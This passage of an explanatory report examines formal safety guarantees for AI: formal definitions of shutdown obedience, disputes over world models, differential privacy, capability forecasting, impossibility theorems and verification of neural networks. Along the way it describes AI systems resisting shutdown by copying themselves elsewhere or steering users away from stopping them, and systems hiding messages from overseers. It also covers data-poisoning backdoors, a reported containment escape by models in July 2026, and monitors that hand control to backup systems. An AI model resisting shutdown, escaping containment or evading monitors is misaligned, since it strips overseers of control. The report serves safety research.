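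| Verifier (levels 0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests; 2: a standard set of tests | 4: automated search for failures; 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 8: a search with a known rate of coverage; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low one on another. For example, even a flawless proof is only as reliable as the simulator it is about. The array proof scores well because its property is so limited. The property needs hardly any world model, its specification is at about level 3, and anyone can read the proof. A chatbot that its developer has only red-teamed is near the bottom of all three scales. Levels can also differ within one system, since an engineer might model a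 sensor very rigorously and the people around it much more loosely.

### Formalising "never resists being turned off"

A first attempt might read: "If the operator asks the system to shut down, it eventually does." *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a definition of roughly this strength and acknowledges that an agent could satisfy it while resisting for some time. For example, a model that spent a week copying itself to other computers before shutting down would meet the definition.

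A deadline closes that gap, and Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, offer a stricter formula, which they call obedience:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

Here H = 0 means the human asks for a shutdown, and S = 0 means the system is off. The "do" means the formula covers what would happen if the request arrived, whether or not the human would really have sent it. In words, the system is certain to shut down if the human asks.

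Carey and Everitt's running example is a highly capable chatbot that its developer has trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. The chatbot might switch off at once if asked, but be so good at steering conversations that nobody ever asks. It would then satisfy the formula even though the user had lost control of it. A system could also make itself indispensable, for instance by taking over an electricity grid so thoroughly that switching the system off would cause a blackout. The operators could still turn it off, but they would have good reason not to.

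The repair adds two conditions. Under "vigilance", the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect a worse outcome from letting the system continue than from stopping it. The system must act so that this stays true, which rules out deceiving the human to avoid a shutdown. Under "caution", shutting the system down must never leave the human worse off, on average, than a neutral level, which Carey and Everitt set at zero.

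They prove that a system that meets all three conditions has an expected value of at least zero for the human. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the system to stop, and the obedient system does. In every other situation, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So the system does at least as well as one that always stops, which has an expected value of at least zero by the caution condition.

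The theorem is sound, but much of the difficulty lies in defining its terms, because vigilance and caution both refer to what is truly good for the human. Carey and Everitt point out that if developers could write that down, they could build a system to pursue it and would have much less need for an off switch. The conditions also permit some manipulation, as long as enough good comes with it. In one of their examples, a system cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

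"Off" needs a definition too. Shutting down a system achieves little if it has handed its work to other agents, so S has to cover those agents as well. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an AI system the goal of being turned off, and warns that the system might first create other powerful systems to make sure that it really was turned off. "Asks" also needs a definition. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes tests in which an agent can check a digital signature to distinguish a genuine shutdown request from text that an outsider has inserted. A signature shows that someone used the right key, but not that the person was entitled to use it or acted freely.

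A system that switches itself off as soon as it starts could meet all three conditions and still be useless. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore requires that an agent neither block nor force its own shutdown, and that it otherwise keep pursuing its objectives effectively. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem considerably reduce a model's performance. It also argues that those who expect agents to resist shutdown have not supplied all the assumptions and evidence their case needs.

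For a training run, a developer could prove a narrower property, that every chip in the cluster stops running the job within a minute of a signed halt command. This property concerns code and hardware, so proving it requires no theory of what is good for people, and it holds regardless of the model's goals. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recommends that regulation move in this direction, towards external gates and permissions, because nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent. The property does not cover copies of the model outside the cluster, so the developer would also need to prove that the weights cannot leave. Even together, the two properties do not establish that the system "never resists".

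### The dispute over world models

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that advanced AI cannot be safe without proofs. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough adversary may find it. This reasoning holds for a computer whose every state the axioms describe. For the wider world, the axioms may be incomplete, so the absence of a proof shows only that some world consistent with them violates the property, and that world may not be ours.

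The critic Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can complete it. He argues that biology and society have no full set of symbolic rules from which a proof could start. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a whole human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a guarantee doesn't need exact predictions. A model can be sound and still leave much unspecified. For example, "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" may be true even if nobody knows the temperature. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one would check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. This test is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The argument is a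 good answer to the demand for exactness, but the paper accepts that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only one route to harm, and a sequence that codes for a toxin would need a different test.

In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro describes a property that can be proved without modelling any biology. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine keeps to the list. This is far easier than proving what effects the sequences would have. It is also a weaker guarantee than the one in the 2023 paper, which described design systems that would synthesise nothing unless it was "provably safe for humans".

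Safety for society is harder still to specify, though the two sides disagree about this less than they seem to. The reply agrees that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety in it, and recommends the approach for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. For a system that might hide messages in its answers, it suggests demanding a proof that each answer is both correct and the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. But few of the tasks people give general-purpose models have a single correct answer.

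Dickson also argues that even perfect rules would be useless without data on the starting state of the world. Researchers at Google needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this argument in a footnote, where they note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. One correct reply to Dickson is that only a model that predicts one exact future needs complete data, while a model that gives ranges can start from ranges. But wide starting ranges tend to produce wide final ranges, and a bound such as "the probability of harm is at most 1" is true but uninformative. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, calls it "risible" to claim that sound and informative bounds of this kind are feasible.

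Dickson also argues that proofs about symbols do not carry over to physical things. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check the lander's software for internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Omohundro replies that engineers already build millions of bridges that stand for decades, using design rules that a computer could check. Another participant in the discussion objects that those rules work because the designers want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. The objection matters for AI because requiring a proof is meant to avoid the need to trust the system that produced the design.

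The framework's other protection against a faulty world model is a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if one really believed the guarantee. That seems too strong, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. But the monitor needs time to act. It can help when a power grid drifts slowly out of range, but much less when an AI system has already sent its weights to another computer.

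Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects more broadly that the framework has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". A developer who once had to show that the system was safe now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. The reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and this one at least writes them down where others can challenge them. Both points seem right. Writing the assumptions down helps a reviewer, but it doesn't show that they are true or make η any smaller.

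Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would itself show that accurate world models are possible. But a safety proof needs a model that covers every plan, which is more than an attacker needs to carry out one.

A programmer who favours formal methods gave perhaps the clearest example of that difference. The example was proving that a program never sends a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. Even a flawless program could do this. To state the property, one would need to describe all the other software the program might reach, including faults nobody has discovered. The programmer noted that one could instead forbid the program from affecting anything, but then it could do nothing useful.

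Omohundro proposes proving the servers secure as well, so that they have no such bugs to trigger. This would work in a world that had replaced its software and hardware, but he expects the period before then to be the most dangerous. A model in training can learn a good deal without affecting anything outside the developer's cluster, so the developer can forbid all outside contact and try to prove that the containment enforces the ban, without having to model every server on the internet. But the containment is itself software, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in their containment.

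Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but the need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. The replies do not fully answer this complaint. He has also called the approach vaporware, which others thought premature because the framework was less than a year old and the British research agency ARIA was already funding tests of it.

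### Who should choose the acceptable risk

Mathematics can show that a risk is below a limit, but not what the limit should be. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide this through "collective deliberation", and suggest that it could set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size as a basis for the specification. The developer would list every assumption behind the claim that its system stays below those limits, and regulators and the public could challenge those assumptions. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the arrangement to drug approval. Society would agree on the standards, and hardware would enforce them automatically. Because the hardware would enforce mistaken standards too, they propose formal rules, such as voting procedures, for changing them.

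A legislature, or a regulator answerable to one, should make the decision, because the developer would keep much of the profit from a risky run while others would bear much of the harm. The developer's engineers are still best placed to estimate δ, and independent experts should question their estimate of η.

The limit must also account for the number of training runs. If each run may carry a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe and developers start 500 runs a year, the combined risk could reach one in 20,000 per year. The authority has to approve the definition of harm and the period T as well as the numerical limit, since a developer could meet almost any limit by counting few harms or by ending T before the model is released.

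## What can be shown before the model's weights exist

A developer who submits a proof before training does not know which network the run will produce. The outcome depends on the random starting weights, the order of the data and, in reinforcement learning, the actions the model samples. The proof therefore has to show that the safety property holds for every network the training program could produce from the data, or for all but a stated small share of runs.

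Proving before training how a model will behave is very hard. The same architecture can translate text harmlessly with one set of weights and write malware with another, so a developer can't prove from the architecture alone that the model will never write malware. The developer would also have to prove that training won't produce weights that make it do so, and no existing theory predicts the result of a large run in that much detail.

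It is easier to prove properties that the weights cannot affect, such as those of the output filter and the network filter described earlier. A developer can also prove some properties of the training procedure, and the clearest success has been in privacy.

### Differential privacy

Suppose a developer trains a model on hospital records. A patient wants to be sure that nobody can use the model to find out whether her record was among them. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, makes this precise. A training program A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set Y of possible outcomes,

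Pr[A(D) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ Y] + δ.

(These ε and δ are unrelated to the error rates that had the same names in the discussion of world models.)

This means that one person's record can barely change the probability of any outcome. The probability can grow by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The factor is 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and 2.72 at ε = 1, but at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. Much of the definition's strength comes from applying to every set Y. Y could be all the networks that correctly complete a sentence about the patient's diagnosis, or a set that no attacker has thought of yet.

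*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) restates the guarantee as a limit on anyone trying to tell whether the developer used a record. If P_FP is the rate at which this person wrongly answers "used" and P_FN the rate at which they wrongly answer "not used", then

e^ε · P_FP + P_FN ≥ 1 − δ,

and the same holds with the two error rates swapped. Take ε = 1 and a negligible δ. Someone who wrongly accuses the developer in 5% of cases can then detect at most 13.6% of the records that the developer did use.

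The usual method modifies ordinary training. For each example, the program computes a gradient, the direction in which that example would move the weights. It shortens any gradient above a fixed length, which limits how far a single example can move the weights. Then it combines the gradients, adds enough random noise to mask any one example's effect, and updates the weights. Each update reveals a little information about the examples, and the developer adds up the total over the planned number of updates.

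The developer chooses the maximum length, the noise and the number of updates before the run starts. *How Private is Your Attention?* (2025) proves that training a simplified version of the networks behind language models is private if the noise exceeds a threshold calculated from settings fixed in advance. The proof does not depend on what the network learns, so a reviewer can check it before the run begins. Later use of the network, including millions of conversations or more training on other people's data, cannot weaken the guarantee, a property known as post-processing. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) describes a practical case, the language model behind the SwiftKey phone keyboard, which was fine-tuned on users' data.

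But the property is very narrow, because the inequality compares two runs and doesn't limit what either produces. If a run without the patient's record would probably yield a model that can design a pathogen, the run with her record may do so too, and both count as private.

Even as a guarantee of privacy, it protects only one record at a time. For a fact that appears in k records, the factor grows to e^(kε), which is again about 22,000 with ε = 1 and ten records. In a dataset of n records, δ also has to be far smaller than 1/n, because a program that simply published one record at random would satisfy the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

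The noise that protects privacy often makes the model perform worse, as *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) notes. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) concerns a tradeoff between protecting the training data and avoiding invented facts. A developer could therefore meet a strict privacy standard and make the model less safe in another respect.

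The same inequality does give some protection against sabotage. Let Y be the set of networks with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers. One planted document can raise the probability of a backdoor to at most e^ε times what it would have been without that document, plus δ. This guarantee is for a single document, and an attacker who can plant one can often plant thousands. It is also only relative, since nobody can calculate the probability of a backdoor in the run without the document.

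### Forecasts from smaller models

Developers have forecasts, not proofs, of what the model will be able to do. The first version of California's SB 1047 asked developers to judge before training whether a model might come close to a hazardous capability, so it would have depended heavily on these forecasts.

Forecasters start by training a series of small models and measuring how well each predicts text that it has not seen. The prediction error falls quite smoothly as the models, the data and the amount of computation grow, so they can fit a curve and extend it to the planned size. The harder step is to get from this error to a score on a particular task. One common formula is

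y = a · exp(c · x) + b,

where x is the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text), y is the task score, and a, b and c are numbers that the forecaster fits to the small models.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) closely followed a scaling-law curve. On the other tasks, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The sudden rises are the most worrying for safety, because the small models' scores show no sign of them.

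The trend also depended on seemingly minor details. Two research groups trained models on some of the same collections of text and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. One group's scores went up and down as scale increased, while the other's followed a smooth curve. The groups had used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices. On a conversational question-answering test, Lourie and colleagues found that measuring perplexity on computer code instead of web text could reverse which of two training collections looked better.

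Forecasting has since improved. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the records of many openly available models to learn how scores tend to develop. The network's average error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard curve, and it also worked on model families outside its training data. That is accurate enough to help a developer plan a run, but a regulator cares most about the few skills that could do great harm, and an average error of 2% can include a very large error on one of them.

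Researchers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. According to *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), two 2022 papers found that researchers could not predict large models' abilities from small ones, and later work blamed how those papers measured ability. If a task takes ten steps and only a perfect result counts, a model whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 95% will see its success rate on the whole task jump from 11% to 60%. Only scoring the individual steps would reveal the steady progress. Lourie and colleagues accept that a better measure sometimes removes a jump, but point to others that remain.

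A smoother measure solves only part of the problem for a safety case. A cyberattack does its damage when every step works, so in this example a forecaster who is off by a few percentage points on each step will be badly wrong about the attack's chance of success.

Even a forecast with an accurate record is not a bound, because it relies on the next model resembling the earlier ones. A bound follows from its assumptions and covers every case within them. The curve may bend just beyond the last data point, or the test may be a poor substitute for the dangerous skill. Reinforcement learning and new tools may add abilities that a curve fitted to pretraining does not capture. Even if nothing changes, a forecast range that has held for 95% of tasks will miss about three tasks out of 66.

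Forecasts are more useful for deciding when to pause a run. Before training starts, the developer could write down an expected score and range for each dangerous skill at each checkpoint, and commit to pausing if the model scores above the range. A forecast that was much too low would then at least lead to a pause, provided the developer had thought to measure that skill.

### Would a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

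Physicists once faced a similar question about a test that nobody could undo. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If fusion released enough heat to fuse the neighbouring air, the fire might spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe worked through the problem and found such a fire "incredibly unlikely", he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

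The best-known version of the argument is a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, date it to 1946, the year after the first nuclear test, Trinity, although people often describe it as the calculation that cleared the way for that test. Before Trinity, the physicists had Bethe's estimates and, by Bethe's account, calculations that Konopinski had made at Los Alamos. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke conclude that nobody could yet call igniting the atmosphere impossible. The report did come before the far more powerful hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s.

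A fire can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. To calculate the gain, the three physicists needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse. They didn't know, so they chose a deliberately pessimistic figure based on the physical size of the nuclei, and assumed that each fusion released as much usable energy as it plausibly could.

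Energy is lost when hot nuclei pass it to the electrons around them, which give it off as X-rays. The X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists calculated the rates of energy loss and gain over a range of temperatures and found that the loss was always larger. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor".

This factor shrinks as the air gets hotter, which they found disquieting, so they added a second argument. To reach the temperatures where the margin was thin, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius, which was far beyond any bomb then planned. In a ball that large, light would also collide with the electrons and carry off still more energy. The report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that a self-sustaining reaction is not "likely" at any temperature.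 They still thought further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and good experiments were lacking.

That work followed in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily such nuclei fuse. Because of secrecy, the experimenters did not learn directly why anyone wanted the data. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed, so its pessimistic guess had been on the safe side.

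The argument worked because energy is conserved and the physicists were examining a single mechanism, so they could set an upper bound on the one quantity they didn't know. Almost the only details of the bomb that mattered were how much air it could heat and to what temperature. The physicists also didn't have to account for a system that might try to get around their calculation.

A developer planning a training run has no comparable law. Nobody knows of a quantity that must run out before a model can do harm, or of a formula that calculates an upper limit on a network's abilities from its size. No complete list exists of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and a capable model may search for ones its developer overlooked. The nearest equivalents are physical limits on the equipment. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the only link out of the building carries one megabyte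 per second, sending an uncompressed copy over that link takes at least 23 days, however capable the model is.

Even the 1940s argument covered only one kind of disaster. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere on a catastrophic scale.

### The "Compton constant"

In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the Trinity test after calculating that the odds of runaway fusion were "slightly less" than one in three million. Bethe later objected that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of it. The number has remained popular, although the physicists' argument produced a ratio of energies, not a probability.

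In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) borrowed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that humans lose control of an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. Max Tegmark, a co-author, wants every company trying to build such a system to calculate this probability. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told The Guardian (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). He argued that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules. His own estimate was 90%.

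Engels and colleagues call the Compton story apocryphal. They give Compton's figure as less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, about 90 times Buck's, so even the historical precedent is uncertain. Estimates for AI differ much more. Their paper cites a negligible probability from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and 10–20% from Dario Amodei.

They also point out that the risk accumulates with repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% probability of permanently losing control and developers make one attempt a month, the probability of still being in control falls to a half in less than six years.

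Asking for a number is reasonable, but "constant" is a misleading name for a probability that depends on the model, its training and the safeguards around it. The paper's estimates come from simplified contests in which one AI system tries to outwit another that is supervising it. The paper acknowledges that estimating the real probability would require more realistic tests. Until such tests exist, a company's Compton constant will mostly reflect its staff's opinions, and a regulator should not treat it as equivalent to the energy calculation.

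### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several recent papers argue that it is mathematically impossible to prove that advanced AI is safe. Their theorems are mostly sound, but what follows from them depends on what each author means by "safe".

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the broadest definition of a safety property. A program computes a function, which gives an output for each input, or no output if the program runs forever. A safety property is any set of such functions that includes at least one and leaves out at least one. Rice's theorem (1953) states that for any such property, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

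The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that someone had a perfect safety checker, and that a program which never outputs anything counts as safe. Pick any unsafe program and call it U. To find out whether some program M stops on an input x, write a new program that does the following:

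1. It runs M on x and throws away the result.
2. It then takes its own input and does exactly what U would do with it.

If M never stops, the new program never gets to the second step, so it outputs nothing and is safe. If M does stop, the new program behaves just like U and is unsafe. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether M stops, which Turing showed no algorithm can do in general. So the perfect checker cannot exist. (If silence counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe program in place of U.)

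The theorem rules out any single method that gives the right answer for all programs. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, as the earlier proof about reading an array shows. The theorem also doesn't apply to a checker that may answer "don't know".

Gumbau Mezquita extends the result to systems that modify themselves, which makes it more relevant to training. For some rules of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next change will preserve its safety status. The paper goes too far in concluding that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A program that switches forever between two harmless functions keeps changing, but it is easy to prove that it stays harmless. A developer can also restrict the rule, for example by accepting only changes that come with a safety proof.

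*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines safety much more narrowly. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe, and it counts as AGI if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties.

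The basic argument uses a program that queries the system about whether that same program will stop. If the system outputs "yes", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe system can't output "yes", because that would be false. So the program stops, and a human who trusts the system can work this out, solving a problem that the system cannot.

This is a neat result, but the harm it identifies is slight, because the system has to say "don't know" about a program built to defeat it. Panigrahy and Sharan note that looser definitions of safety and trust may be compatible with general intelligence. Their definition of safety also has little to do with catastrophe, since a system could help build a weapon without making a false claim.

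*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) defines safety as a property of a single interaction, which is safe if its output complies with a written policy for the given input. The paper measures an interaction's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it. It proves that no fixed proof system can show, once n is large enough, that a particular interaction both complies with the policy and has complexity above n. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the interaction, so its complexity could not be above n.

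Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. But the obstacle is proving that something is complex, which a regulator doesn't need to do. Suppose a policy requires the first bit of every output to be zero. About half of all possible outputs comply, many of them extremely complex, and a trivial program can check every one. The paper's practical advice to attach a proof to each output is still sensible, and it doesn't depend on Hasan's conclusion.

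Unlike programs in general, a finished network could in principle be tested on every possible input. Its weights are fixed, its numbers have limited precision, and it accepts inputs only up to a certain length, so the number of possible inputs is finite. Gumbau Mezquita grants this for any fixed finite system. In practice, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to test one by one. Cleverer methods can sometimes reduce the computation needed. An agent that can save files and read them back is harder to analyse, because its behaviour depends on the computer as well as the network.

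These theorems don't prevent a regulator from requiring a proof and rejecting any developer who cannot supply one. Some safe systems would be rejected too, but a regulator could accept that. Developers could build the same rule into the training procedure. After the last update, a sound verifier (one that never declares a false property proved) would examine the network, and the program would delete the weights unless the verifier found a proof. The developer could then prove, before the run starts, that any network the procedure outputs has the required property, which would satisfy the demand for a guarantee covering every possible outcome. But this guarantee would not protect anyone during training, and if verifying a large network took too much computation, the procedure would delete every model it produced.

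## Proving properties of a trained network

Once a developer has a checkpoint, a verifier can check whether a property holds for that one set of weights on every input in a stated region, without having to allow for every network that training might produce. Verifiers now do this routinely for networks with thousands or millions of weights, but no published proof does it for a frontier model. The closest results are for language models with 4 to 70 billion weights, and each covers only the answers to a single prompt.

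### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks rely on an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y is never more than 1.

Interval bound propagation, the method which takes the least computation, passes a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the method ignores how h₁ and h₂ are related. They can't both be positive, since h₁ is positive only when x₁ is the larger input and h₂ only when x₂ is.

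Splitting the problem into two cases recovers that fact. If x₁ is at least x₂, then x₂ − x₁ is zero or negative, so h₂ = 0. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 1, and so does y. If x₁ is less than x₂, the same argument with the inputs swapped shows that h₁ = 0 and y is at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

A more refined kind of bound propagation needs no split here. Instead of plain ranges, it carries straight-line formulas in the inputs. When z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line joining its two endpoints:

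ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When the verifier adds the two formulas, the inputs cancel and leave y ≤ 1. In larger networks, the gaps between each line and the true curve add up from layer to layer, so the best tools use both formulas and splits.

### Branch and bound, and why the cases multiply

Branch and bound turns this case-splitting into a general procedure. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole input region and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise, it searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If it finds none, it picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and splits the problem in two, assuming one sign in each branch. Within each branch that ReLU is linear, so the bounds tighten. The verifier drops any branch whose bounds now prove the property and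 keeps splitting the rest. It finishes with a proof if no branches remain, with a counterexample if it finds one, or with no answer if time runs out.

Each split can double the number of branches, so k undecided ReLUs can lead to 2ᵏ branches. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a standard test case called ACAS Xu, which consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, so splitting on all of them could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, branches. The best verifiers still settle most questions about these networks within seconds, because the bounds alone determine the sign of many ReLU inputs and one split often determines several more. In the hand example, assuming that x₁ is at least x₂ determined both.

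A verifier can also split the range of each input. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so halving each range gives 32 smaller regions. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, so halving each range gives 2³⁰⁷² regions. Some tools therefore split inputs in small problems and ReLUs in larger networks. In the worst case, a thousand times more computing power allows only about ten more rounds of splitting.

### How hard the problem is

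Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input, in a region described by linear inequalities, leads to an output that breaks a linear property. It is in NP because anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. It is NP-complete because one can also rewrite every other problem in NP as a problem of this kind without making it enormously longer.

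One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, shows how the rewriting works for 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether v variables can each be set to true or false so that all c short clauses are satisfied. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turns each such formula into a network with v inputs, one layer of c + 2v ReLUs and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy every clause. The second is positive whenever any of the inputs is not 0 or 1. A verifier that determines whether the first output can be at least 1 while the second is at most 0 has therefore determined whether the formula can be satisfied.

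A verifier that handled every ReLU network in polynomial time would therefore prove that P equals NP, which is still an open question. Some researchers derived stronger lower bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time. AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so those lower bounds are no longer supported. The NP-completeness result did not depend on the hypothesis. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also does not automatically give a faster verifier, because rewriting a network as a formula may take many variables for each weight, which can cancel the gain.

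For a regulator, a counterexample is easier to check than a proof that none exists. A counterexample is short, and anyone can check it by running the network. A proof has to cover every branch, and most complexity theorists believe that some true properties have no short proof. The competition does not yet require tools to produce a proof certificate; Ladner and colleagues call that a longer-term goal. For now, a reviewer who receives a "proved" verdict usually has to trust the whole verifier, a large and complicated program, instead of a small checker.

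### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 16 benchmarks in the regular track, the main part of the contest. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, was built by a team based at the University of Illinois and combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 tasks (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182.

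Most image benchmarks ask about local robustness, meaning that a network gives one test image the same label however someone alters its pixels within a small limit. Others ask whether a controller keeps a system stable or a power-grid model respects the limits of its lines. The following benchmarks give an idea of the range, with the share that α,β-CROWN solved:

| Benchmark | Weights | Property | Tasks | Solved |
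|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Variants of a sentence get the same classification | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice to aircraft follows set rules | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives tiny changes to an image | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small changes to a photo | 45 | 80%, all counterexamples |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Label survives small changes to an image | 200 | 88.5% |
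| VGG-16 | 138 million | Label survives changes to some or all pixels | 18 | 100% |

Almost a third of the tasks came from safeNLP, and without them the winner's overall share falls from 94% to 91%. Other benchmarks consist of tasks that their designers picked for being hard, and the time limits were short, at 20 seconds for safeNLP and about two minutes for ACAS Xu. The percentages are therefore better suited to comparing tools than to estimating the chance that a new network will be verifiable.

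SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much splitting contributes. It looks for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs.

Even VGG-16, with 138 million weights, is less than a thousandth of the size of a model with hundreds of billions. Size is only part of the difficulty, since the verifiers did better on VGG-16 than on the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. The vision transformers are the more relevant comparison because language models are transformers too. The test transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers swapped one standard component for another to make verification easier, but the winner still left 77 of the 200 tasks unsolved.

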